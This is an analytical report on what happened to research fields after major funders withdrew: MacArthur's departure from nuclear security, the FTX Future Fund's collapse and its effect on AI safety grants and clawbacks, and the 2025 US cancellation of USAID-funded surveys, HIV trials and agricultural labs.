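Deterrence theory holds that nuclear weapons keep the peace because any attacker would face devastating retaliation. When the MacArthur Foundation announced the first 28 recipients, it wrote that it hoped to fund research that would begin "challenging, and ultimately replacing" deterrence theory as the main way of thinking about nuclear strategy. The foundation was much less prescriptive with established organisations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Stimson Center, Harvard's Managing the Atom project and others received flexible grants that they could spend on salaries or rent.

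The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws mainly on 62 interviews held between December 2022 and July 2024, about half with grantees and half with outside experts and other funders. The evaluators also read grant reports and publications, and catalogued the field's output on a few themes. Their method was limited because many interviewees had received MacArthur's money and there was no comparison group of similar organisations without final grants. The interviews also ended within months of the programme's end, before most of its long-term effects could appear.

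Support for established organisations received the highest rating, but that rating partly reflects the organisations' efforts to raise money. All ten organisations had taken steps to do so, and nearly half had found at least some replacement for MacArthur's grants. Most still worried about whether they could carry on as before, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis.

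The deterrence projects had brought together a more varied group of scholars, but two years was too short for much rigorous research. Grantees and experts agreed that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed. On nuclear power, grantees came to understand the different camps better. Many people had also become more willing to accept nuclear energy, though this was probably due more to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 than to the grants. Specialists in nuclear energy and in nuclear security still distrusted each other.

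Efforts to bring new people into the field had results at first. Grantees introduced or maintained 63 policies and practices to make the field more diverse and inclusive, 33 of which began during the final grants. Some people who went through their programmes found jobs in the field. But a few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently arrived were the first to leave, because funding was short and working conditions were poor.

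The evaluators wrote that MacArthur had left at "a sensitive moment". International tension was rising, opinion on nuclear weapons had become more polarised, and efforts to diversify the field were meeting resistance. They described parts of the old field as declining and new parts as not yet fully formed. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers found it hard to establish themselves.

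### Support or another change of direction

MacArthur used half of the money for the four aims to give organisations more time, and grantees called this support invaluable. With the other half, it asked a field that was about to lose its largest funder to take up three priorities that MacArthur had chosen. Its staff described the final grants as a strong pivot and concluded, among other lessons, that a foundation should involve people on the ground more deeply when it sets a strategy.

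The foundation had a reasonable argument for new priorities. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, it expected a field with more diverse people and ideas to do better in policy debates and attract money more easily. If a field has had the same leaders for decades, funding only its existing organisations may keep it from becoming more diverse. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the final phase, also wrote that this phase put less emphasis on specific policy results, so the foundation had at least learned from the failure of its previous bet.

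MacArthur was trying to change a field's direction with $4.3 million over two or three years. Established scientists are expensive to redirect, as Myers found in biomedicine. Policy scholars cost far less than biomedical laboratories, but MacArthur still had very little money and time to replace a theory that nuclear powers have relied on since the 1950s.

The timing hurt recruitment most. MacArthur paid to bring people into the field and then removed much of the money that could have kept them there. Organisations that have to cut staff often lose their newest employees first, so a departing funder probably helps young people more by paying their salaries for a few years than by funding another training programme. One grantee proposed something similar, a permanent endowment for a nuclear policy fellowship.

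### Who came in, and with how much

MacArthur's departure attracted at least one new funder. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on reducing catastrophic risks, says the closure of MacArthur's programme prompted it to consider funding nuclear security. It hired Carl Robichaud, who had led Carnegie's nuclear grant-making for more than a decade. Toma expected Longview to give about $10 million a year. If it did, the field would be only about $5 million a year short once MacArthur's final grants ran out.

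That forecast now looks optimistic. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to give money where it does the most good, suggests that smaller donors give Longview's nuclear team $3 million or more a year to pick up some of the work MacArthur had abandoned. That would be an odd suggestion if the team already had $10 million. The post adds that Open Philanthropy, by far that community's biggest funder, was not supporting the area.

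In April 2025 Carnegie announced a consortium with Longview, the peacebuilding group PAX sapiens, Founders Pledge (a charity whose entrepreneur members promise to give away part of their wealth) and an anonymous donor. The consortium started with up to $10.2 million for two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). That left about $3 million a year from the other members, some of which they might have given anyway, compared with the roughly $15 million a year that MacArthur had been giving.

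The consortium received nearly 500 applications for its first round and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects in January 2026, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). About one applicant in 40 succeeded. The promising proposals came to more than $68 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, so many of those rejected were evidently good. A Swedish funder, the Global Challenges Foundation, joined the consortium that January, and a second call for proposals followed in May.

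Carnegie announced its own grants on the same day in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026). These grants include its share of the consortium's projects, which came to just under $3 million. Counting that share once, the two announcements total about $10.7 million, much of it to be spent over more than one year.

Carnegie, which describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, supplied about 55 per cent of the consortium's first round. The round's effective number of funders was therefore between 1.8 and 3.3, lower than the number of members. But each member decides for itself which proposals to support, and 11 of the 12 projects have more than one backer, which should give those projects some protection if a single funder leaves.

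### Budgets, staff and topics after the exit

MacArthur gave the Arms Control Association $400,000 a year, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget. The Equal Justice Initiative lost about the same share when JEHT closed without notice, but the association had more than two years to plan and expected to receive some of the final grants. Tierney's centre relied less on MacArthur, and he described its operations as very stable. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was grateful for the three years' warning but said the withdrawal was already disruptive.

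Other leaders spoke of painful staff cuts and expected some groups to close. MacArthur's evaluators did not say in their summary how many jobs were lost, so the scale of the cuts is uncertain. The new funding protects jobs less than MacArthur's did. MacArthur often gave general support for several years at a time, while the consortium's *Call for Proposals* (2025) offered $50,000 to $750,000 over two years for specific projects. A think tank can pay a researcher from a project grant, but must find another grant when the project ends.

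University programmes kept at least one large funder. MacArthur's final grants supported centres at Harvard, Stanford and Middlebury. Carnegie's January 2026 grants included $2.4 million for five universities: $800,000 for Princeton, $600,000 for Harvard and smaller sums for MIT, Dartmouth and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Several of these grants pay for training as well as research. Carnegie also gave money to a long-running fellowship for people starting careers in nuclear policy.

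The topics changed considerably. Of the consortium's first 12 projects, three concern nuclear weapons or escalation in outer space, and several others concern China or how to stop a crisis from escalating. Longview particularly wants research on how AI could affect nuclear command and the stability of deterrence. Only one of the 12 projects deals directly with weapons-usable material, and it aims to estimate how much China has. Judging by their titles, none is about making the field more diverse or nuclear power and the climate. Two look for ways to improve deterrence or restore it after it fails, whereas MacArthur had wanted to replace deterrence theory.

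The funders' preferences explain only part of this change. China has been expanding its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. MacArthur would probably have moved some of its money towards these problems too. But these events don't fully explain why MacArthur's final priorities disappeared so quickly from the new grants. Diversity and climate change mattered to MacArthur across many of its programmes, while Longview and Founders Pledge focus mainly on catastrophic risks.

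### Renewal or lasting damage

Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" but also thought MacArthur's exit gave the field a chance to improve. In her view, little had changed since the campaigns against nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and some funders gave favourite organisations enough to survive but too little to do their best work. She thought a shortage of money could force weak groups to merge or close, and that new donors could change the unsettled field more cheaply than usual. Persbo and Seyle similarly blame part of the funding crisis on a lack of new ideas and people. Both work for PAX sapiens, so they were also making a case for the consortium they had joined.

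Krepon, who had worked on arms control at the Stimson Center with MacArthur's support, rejected the idea that the foundation's bet had failed. He argued that success in this field often means that something terrible does not happen, so every year without nuclear war is a success for those who fund its prevention. He also noted that the rising stock market had increased MacArthur's assets, so it could have afforded to stay. The foundation has continued to expand since. *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) announced larger budgets, and the foundation's Big Bets now include one on AI.

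Krepon is right that a goal such as eliminating all plutonium stockpiles was a poor test of four decades of work. But his own test is too easy to pass, because a funder that counts every peaceful year as a success can never discover that its grants are useless. James McKeon, who manages nuclear grants at Carnegie, acknowledged the difficulty when the consortium began. He told Axios for *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) that one could call every day without the use of a nuclear weapon a success, but that Carnegie wanted to be more specific. A funder could judge its grants by smaller results, such as whether officials used a proposal or whether two governments kept talking. MacArthur's own evaluators had found real progress by that standard.

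Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on 2025 as the time when the field was "revitalized". The large number of applications gives him some support, because it suggests that many capable people still want to do this work. It doesn't show how many experienced specialists left between 2021 and 2025, or whether they would return. The consortium could pay for only about 8 per cent of the promising proposals by value, so the main shortage in 2026 was probably money rather than ideas.

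The evidence so far favours the grantees' view that the exit did harm, though less than a sudden collapse would have done. The notice and the final grants kept the main organisations open and gave them time to look for other donors. But not enough new money came in, and the consortium appeared more than a year after the final payments were due to end. Unlike ARPA, which handed its materials laboratories to the NSF, MacArthur had no successor ready when it announced its departure.

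## The FTX collapse and AI safety, 2022 to 2025

Longview Philanthropy moved into nuclear security after MacArthur left, partly with money from the FTX Future Fund. That fund collapsed in November 2022, nine months after its launch, which may help explain why Longview later gave less than Toma had forecast. The collapse mattered more in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because the Future Fund had quickly become one of the field's largest donors.

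The fund grew out of the effective altruism movement, which advises people on their careers as well as donations. Some of the movement's members, known as longtermists, prioritize protecting future generations, so they work on dangers such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

### A second large funder

Sam Bankman-Fried decided at 20 to make as much money as possible so he could give it away. He worked as a trader and then founded the FTX exchange. At one point he was worth more than $22 billion, according to Fortune (2022). In its February 2022 launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) promised to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues also contributed.

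Outsiders could check very little about the new donor. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine, wrote below the announcement that the university had been unable to confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status, and one at Santa Cruz asked twice for basic details. A tax document would not have exposed the fraud at FTX, just as Picower's tax return did not expose Madoff's.

The fund wanted to test ways of giving money away fast. The most unusual was regranting, which gave independent part-time grant-makers a budget to spend on projects they knew about. FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21 regrantors, most with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars. By April the fund had more than 100 regrantors. Its staff checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours.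 The fund also ran an open competition, which attracted more than 1,700 applications in three weeks.

Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by mid-2022. The table shows how the fund chose them, with amounts rounded to the nearest million.

| Who chose the project | Grants | Money | AI grants | Money for AI |
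|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff, from the open competition | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

Regrantors therefore made most of the AI grants and directed about half of the AI money. AI safety had gained many new people who could approve grants, as well as a new source of funds.

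*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund gave $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The table covers a shorter period, so the $32 million is not a share of the $132 million.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. That was far more than the $100 million a year that *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) predicted would put the Future Fund at a similar level. The two funders were much closer in AI safety. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on the field in 2023, and the Future Fund had spent $32 million in roughly six months. If the Future Fund had survived and kept up that pace, it would probably have become the larger funder of AI safety.

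The Future Fund does not quite fit the definition of a dominant funder, because it was too new for the whole field to depend on it and Open Philanthropy had enough wealth to replace it. But a student or small project with no other grant depended on it completely, and 119 of its first 262 grants were for less than $50,000.

The two funders also were not fully independent of each other, although their money came from separate fortunes. Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, had been a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, and his team relied on former colleagues there for advice. Regranting reduced this overlap somewhat, though many regrantors came from the same movement.

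### Nine days in November

On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, held much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX issued. If FTX got into trouble, the token would lose its value and Alameda would get into trouble too. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said his company would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of that money.

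FTX stopped most withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed that day to buy the company but backed out the next. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 towards his fees and living costs, and he expected the money in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he read about FTX, he did not realise at first that the news affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

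Howcroft found that the fund had awarded more than $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at leading universities, and calculated that university projects had received over $13 million in total. The Harvard and MIT scientists who lost Picower's money had kept their laboratories running on other grants, but Kettnaker had no second grant, and being at a famous university did not help him.

### Giving the money back

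People who had already received their grants had a different problem, because US bankruptcy law allows clawbacks of some payments made in the 90 days before a filing. The rule is meant to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors ahead of others, and it doesn't require proof of fraud. For FTX, the 90 days began in mid-August 2022, so many grantees paid after that assumed they were most at risk.

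Earlier grants were also at risk, because the separate two-year rule on fraudulent transfers reached back to November 2020, before the Future Fund existed. The exception for charitable gifts helped little, because much of the money had come from Bankman-Fried's companies rather than from him personally.

In February 2023 the estate asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue. About a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund contacted Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer. By April, none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and he told Howcroft that many planned to wait. A small organisation that waited had to keep money in the bank that it might otherwise have spent on research.

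The Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* explains why that group chose not to wait. The center, which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, had received $1.25 million. It decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law required, and set it aside. By 2024 it had returned the grant to the estate, less its legal and administrative costs. The center called its decision straightforward because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters willing to replace it. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had spent their grants on work they would not otherwise have done.

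Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI safety appeared. It had received around $4 million of FTX money through its parent organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and by the time FTX failed it had spent nearly all of it on LessWrong, shared offices and a forum for AI alignment research. Lightcone offered the FTX estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate refused without making a counter-offer. On 13 May 2024 the estate sued both organisations, and PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the case as a fraudulent transfer claim.

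Lightcone later settled the clawback claim. In a passage quoted on a discussion forum by CinnasVerses, a critic of the group, Lightcone wrote that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of AI safety's largest donors, had helped it pay. A clawback can therefore cost a field more than the original grant, because other donors pay for the settlement as well as the work.

The largest known settlement involved Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several of the movement's main organisations, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that the charities paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, which would have been harder to recover. Effective Ventures said that the settlement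 money had come either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use. This mattered for fundraising because few people want their donations to go to a bankrupt company's creditors.

A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. The charities still decided to turn their projects into separate legal organisations, partly because sharing a legal structure had exposed every project to claims arising from one donor's gifts.

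The estate was still gathering information about other recipients in October 2023, when it asked the court for a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The subpoena was for records of payments and contracts, and would not in itself have forced the center to repay anything. BERI, a charity that supports university researchers working on existential risk, returned all of its FTX money after settlement talks.

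The estate tried to recover the largest gifts first. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes an independent examiner's finding that FTX made over 1,200 charitable donations and that the estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. Effective Ventures presumably accounts for more than a third of that sum. The estate's lawyers decided that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they were worth, but many people with grants of less than $50,000 had received demand letters. The deadline for new lawsuits passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, so these small grantees spent up to two years not knowing whether they would have to repay.

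Some grantees still felt that they owed the money after the legal risk ended. One, who blogs at Aceso Under Glass, had about $6,000 left from a $33,000 grant at that point and concluded in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that the remainder should go to the victims or to another good cause.

The case for charities repaying the money became less clear as the estate recovered. Axios' *FTX, Alameda ordered to pay $12.7B to creditors* (2024) reported that most creditors would get back more than their assets had been worth in dollars on the day of the bankruptcy. But cryptocurrency prices were very low that day, and customers who had owned bitcoin missed the later rise. Many creditors had also sold their claims to investors who specialise in bankruptcies, so some of what the charities returned may have gone to those investors instead of FTX's customers.

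The FTX estate also raised money for creditors by selling its shares in Anthropic, an AI company. FTX and its executives had given or promised more than $530 million to AI organisations, according to New York Times figures quoted in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, but $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic. FTX invested in 2021 and still held about 7.8 per cent of the company when a judge allowed the estate to sell, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic*. DL News puts the initial proceeds at $900 million, and further sales in 2024 brought the total to roughly $1.3 billion, far more than the estate recovered from charities.

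### Open Philanthropy's rescue

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it was poorer than it had been a year earlier. Its report *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* says that its available assets fell by half and then recovered half of the loss. Its money came mainly from a founder of Facebook, and technology shares and cryptocurrency had both fallen sharply in 2022, so the two funders' assets were correlated.

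Within days, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, said the foundation would honour its existing commitments and protect its core grantees from damaging disruption. But it paused most new longtermist grants while it worked out what it could afford, and warned that it would have to choose among many more projects and fund a smaller share of them.

Open Philanthropy then invited applications from people affected by the collapse, whether the Future Fund had never paid them or they wanted to return money they had received. The form was short and asked applicants to attach their old proposals instead of writing new ones. But Open Philanthropy judged these applications by almost the same standard as any others, giving some weight to stability, and expected to reject some of them, possibly a "sizeable fraction". It also declined to promise grantees that it would cover future clawbacks.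 One reader pointed out that such a promise could backfire, because the FTX estate would have more reason to sue a penniless student if a rich foundation had agreed to pay.

The work Open Philanthropy rescued included Tom Goldstein's research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise to cases unlike those in their training data, which received $350,000 over three years. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy also recommended $1.25 million over two years to the Alignment Research Center. This was the same amount as the center's FTX grant, but Open Philanthropy described it as general support, not as a replacement.

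A further $753,162 helped individual grantees change careers. Open Philanthropy lists its grants to organisations separately, so this was only part of the rescue. At $25,000 each, the Long-Term Future Fund's median grant for AI safety, the money would have supported about 30 people. (The Long-Term Future Fund is a smaller donor that specialises in individuals and small groups.)

Others moved faster with less money. The Nonlinear Fund, a small AI safety donor, announced emergency funding on 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy. A job-matching service for the fund's grantees followed on 21 November. But by early December, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, another possible source of bridge funding, seemed to have stopped paying even grants it had already approved.

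Open Philanthropy lifted its pause around the end of the year. To set a new standard, its staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and divided the list into tiers. They would fund new grants as good as those in the top four tiers, and under certain conditions those as good as the fifth. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* estimates that only 40 to 70 per cent of its own recent grants, by value, would have met the new standard.

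The foundation set this bar by asking how long its capital should last. If a fund earns a yearly return of $r$ after inflation and wants to spend a constant amount until it runs out after $T$ years, it can spend this fraction of its starting capital each year:

$$s = \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-T}}$$

A fund that earns 5 per cent a year can spend about 8 per cent a year for 20 years before running out, or about 5.5 per cent for 50 years. Karnofsky wrote that under the new bar Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending could roughly double before the money was on course to run out in 20 years. That implies spending of about 4 per cent a year, less than the expected return, so the capital would have kept growing. He expected good projects to multiply over the next few years and wanted to have money for them.

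Open Philanthropy could therefore have replaced more of the lost grants if it had been willing to save less. Some readers of its first announcement wanted it to spend more for a year or so. One argued that each extra dollar would do more good than usual, because the people and ideas were still there and the Future Fund's staff had already vetted them. Another replied that FTX's support did not prove a project was worth keeping, and suggested three-month exit grants for weaker projects.

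Both arguments have some merit. The Future Fund deliberately took risks and made decisions quickly, so some of its projects would probably have ended anyway. But Open Philanthropy's caution hurt people who had just left a job or started a degree. Ganguli's study of Soviet scientists suggests that even a small grant at such a moment can keep someone in research for years.

### More money in one place

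Without the Future Fund, AI safety depended more on Open Philanthropy. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists the main donors in 2023 as Open Philanthropy (about $46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million, mostly from Tallinn), the National Science Foundation (a planned $10 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4.3 million). By these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about half of this money, and the effective number of funders was about 2.6.

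If the Future Fund had kept giving at its 2022 pace of about $64 million a year, and the other funders had given the same amounts as they did, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 30 per cent and the effective number about 3.3. The real difference may have been smaller, because Tallinn might have given less if FTX's money had still been available.

These figures understate the concentration because Open Philanthropy also funded other funders. In 2023 it gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million, nearly half of what the fund gave away that year, and it paid for a quarter of the National Science Foundation's two-year programme. Its share of AI safety funding had risen to 57 per cent by 2024, according to updated figures posted below *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

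The concentration of funding also made it harder for newcomers to guess what they could get funded. Open Philanthropy did not publish its ranked list of grants, partly because the standard it set only made sense to staff who knew those grants. A commenter on the announcement, who helped to start new charities, wrote that this uncertainty made their team more hesitant to found longtermist organisations. Others saw good reasons for secrecy, since a public list would have labelled groups as second or third rate on the basis of a quick exercise. Open Philanthropy had ranked its own grants and some of its former rival's on one list, and its opinion now mattered to almost everyone in the field.

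People in the movement tried to spread out funding decisions again. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes several new funders, four of which committed a total of between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in 2023, though it was unclear how much of this was new money. Two Open Philanthropy employees resigned or planned to resign as chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and the Infrastructure Fund to make the funds more independent.

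Manifund, an online funding platform, revived regranting for AI safety in 2023, but on a much smaller scale. The Future Fund's regrantors had directed $11 million to AI in less than four months, while all of Manifund's grants to the field in 2024 came to about $1.5 million. The loss of this quick, decentralised funding is the easiest to document of the changes that followed the collapse.

### After ChatGPT

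OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Governments and companies soon became much more interested in AI safety. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. In October the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced a $10 million fund, and OpenAI announced another $10 million in December.

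In total, these new sources promised far more than the Future Fund had given to AI safety, but the money came too late for many of the people who had lost grants. Kettnaker had to leave Cambridge almost three months before the British announcement and ten months before OpenAI's. The shortage also continued for small projects. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund expected to be about $450,000 a month short over six months. The post also estimates that the collapse had reduced expected longtermist funding by perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though FTX might never have given that much even if it had been solvent.

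The new donors also had different priorities. The Frontier Model Forum wanted better ways to evaluate AI models and find their weaknesses by attacking them. OpenAI's programme supported research on how models work internally and how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The Future Fund had supported technical work too, but had also invited professionals and students to leave their current work and try almost any idea that might protect the long-term future. A philosopher of computer science would have had trouble qualifying for the companies' programmes.

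The two company programmes supplied almost 12 per cent of the AI safety funding counted for 2024. Researchers who depend on such grants may find it harder to criticise the companies that pay them, although the programmes still gave much less than Open Philanthropy. AI companies also paid for their own safety teams. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that these teams cost four companies about $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

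The growing AI companies hired some of the people affected by the collapse. Of the Future Fund's five staff, Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI and Avital Balwit joined Anthropic. Both were unusually well connected, so their careers reveal little about what happened to a student with a $30,000 grant. The evidence about ordinary grantees and about which projects closed is mostly anecdotal. Some grantees must have found jobs in the expanding field, perhaps better ones than they had lost. If one person left research in January 2023 and another entered that summer, a count of the field's size would not show the change.

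ChatGPT's release did not depend on anything that happened at FTX, so AI safety would probably have grown after 2022 even if FTX had survived. The field as it is now should be compared with the larger and more varied one that might have existed if the Future Fund, or an honest donor like it, had still been making grants when public interest rose. The Future Fund already had more than 100 regrantors looking for projects, so it could have moved quickly.

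The damage may be easier to see in biosecurity than in AI safety. By mid-2022 the Future Fund had given $30 million to work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes, 50% more than it had given to AI, and ChatGPT did not bring this work a comparable surge of new donors. Open Philanthropy names pandemic prevention alongside AI as an area where the collapse left a "sizable funding gap". If small biosecurity projects closed after 2022 while similar AI projects recovered, the difference would give a rough idea of how much harm the AI boom concealed.

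## The US government ends aid and research grants, 2025 and 2026

The US government began cancelling research grants in 2025 because a new administration objected to some of the research, to some of the universities doing it, and to one of the agencies paying for it. Unlike FTX, which stopped paying researchers because it had run out of money, the government still had plenty of money.

The cuts began with the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. President Trump froze foreign aid on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Stop-work orders soon followed, and on 1 July the State Department took over what was left of the agency. The administration ended more than $76.5 billion of USAID's multi-year awards, nearly half of the total, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. Research was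 a small part of this, but USAID was the dominant funder of some work that few other donors wanted to pay for.

### Basic data on ninety countries

Many poorer countries do not register every birth and death, so researchers estimate child mortality and fertility by interviewing a sample of households. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) did this in more than 90 countries, roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. USAID was the main funder, and the American company ICF ran the programme.

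These surveys supplied 16 per cent of the data on deaths of children under five in the United Nations' 2024 population estimates, and 57 per cent for the least developed countries, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). For some countries, they supply 80 to 90 per cent of all the data the UN uses.

In February 2025 the administration ended ICF's contract, which was worth $236.8 million and ran from 2024 to 2029. More than two dozen surveys stopped. The Gates Foundation, which had not expected the termination, responded that July with $39 million over three years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $4 million.

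The contract was worth about $47 million a year. The two foundations' money comes to about $14 million a year, less than a third of that, if Bloomberg's gift covers the same period. About 20 per cent of USAID's money had paid for core work, including data and tools that were free for anyone to use, according to PRB's *2025 DHS Meeting Report* (2025). At the contract's average rate, that would be about $9.5 million a year, so the foundations could pay for the core work and still fund some surveys.

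By May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months, and 15 surveys were under way. Countries that had never depended on USAID's money continued their surveys without interruption, while others were still looking for a funder. The DHS Program says it can no longer properly support some services, including its user forum and training materials. The rescue also left out surveys of health facilities and updates to the questionnaires. Researchers can still use the old data and get some new data, but it will be harder to add questions about problems that nobody was asking about in 2024.

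The Gates grant ends in 2028. Jacob Adetunji of the foundation said in May 2026 that the effort had attracted few other donors and that he did not know what would happen after the grant. Most of the rescue money comes from one funder (the effective number of funders is about 1.2), although governments and bodies such as the World Bank also pay for individual surveys. A UN task force plans to propose a long-term solution in March 2027. If each country has to arrange its own survey, the richer ones will probably manage it, and the data will become harder to compare.

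### HIV trials stopped partway

The closure of USAID ended six HIV research projects, according to *HIV Prevention Pipeline* (2026), a chart by the HIV prevention advocacy group AVAC. Stopping a clinical trial suddenly is harder than stopping a survey, because participants may still be using the product being tested.

MATRIX, a nine-year programme with a planned budget of $200 million, was developing HIV prevention products that women could control themselves. Women in South Africa and Zimbabwe were testing placebo vaginal rings when the order to stop arrived. GHTC (2026), a coalition that lobbies for global health research, reports that USAID refused to let the researchers continue even temporarily to provide follow-up care. The researchers used their own institutions' money to bring the women back and remove the rings, while trying to counter rumours that the rings were unsafe.

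Donors later paid to finish some of the analysis. Researchers recovered stranded samples from a trial of a fast-dissolving insert, for example, and completed a study of a monthly film. But by March 2026 nobody had paid to develop these products further. A trial of HIV prevention drugs in pregnancy, due to enrol 500 to 800 mothers and infants, had not resumed either, so doctors still lack the safety evidence it would have produced.

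ADVANCE, a programme of vaccine and prevention research under the non-profit IAVI, also lost a trial just as it was about to begin, and the researchers had to throw away the expired vaccines. IAVI laid off about 90 per cent of the programme's staff, GHTC (2026) reports. A study of 1,200 girls and young women in several countries stopped midway, and hundreds of participants in Uganda and Zambia lost access to prevention products. The South African government continued a smaller version of the study, but only in South Africa.

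The BRILLIANT consortium, a group of African scientists, won $45.6 million from USAID in 2023 to develop an HIV vaccine, according to *Africa’s HIV vaccine research at a crossroads*, from the South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC). It was about to enrol its first participants when the money stopped. The virologist Penny Moore and her colleagues then applied to "literally, any funder in any country", as she put it in Michigan Public's *The near death -- and last-minute reprieve -- of a trial* (2026). They raised a little over $2 million from the Gates Foundation and SAMRC.

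This was enough to start one arm of the study in January 2026, according to IAVI's *HIV Vaccine Awareness Day 2026* (2026). The consortium had planned to work in several countries because HIV varies a great deal across Africa, but the new trial is only in South Africa. South Africa paid for the research that mattered most to it, and nobody had the same reason to pay for research in Uganda and Zambia. South Africa's decision resembles that of Michigan's legislature, which replaced JEHT's money for a programme the state was already running.

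The NIH, the obvious alternative funder for American partners, is part of the same government as USAID, and in May 2025 it decided not to renew its two large HIV vaccine consortia, at Duke University and Scripps Research. HIV vaccine researchers now depend more on the Gates Foundation, which also paid for two other vaccine trials that IAVI started in 2025 and 2026. The foundation announced in May 2025 that it would spend all its money and close by 2045, so these researchers have advance notice that its funding will end.

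### Agricultural laboratories with new aims

USAID also paid for 17 Feed the Future Innovation Labs, in which American universities worked with researchers in poorer countries on crops, livestock and rural incomes. The government cancelled 16 of them. The other, a cereals laboratory at Kansas State University, resumed work in April 2025 after a three-month freeze, according to APLU's *Feed the Future Innovation Labs Summary*.

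Universities and private donors kept some of the work going for a while. The University of Illinois found enough money to keep its soybean laboratory open until 15 April, when it was due to close. Founders Pledge then gave about $1 million to fund it for another year, according to the university's *$1M gift to keep Soybean Innovation Lab operational after USAID closure*. David Hughes, who ran a laboratory on crop threats at Penn State, continued his work through a company he had founded a few months before USAID closed.

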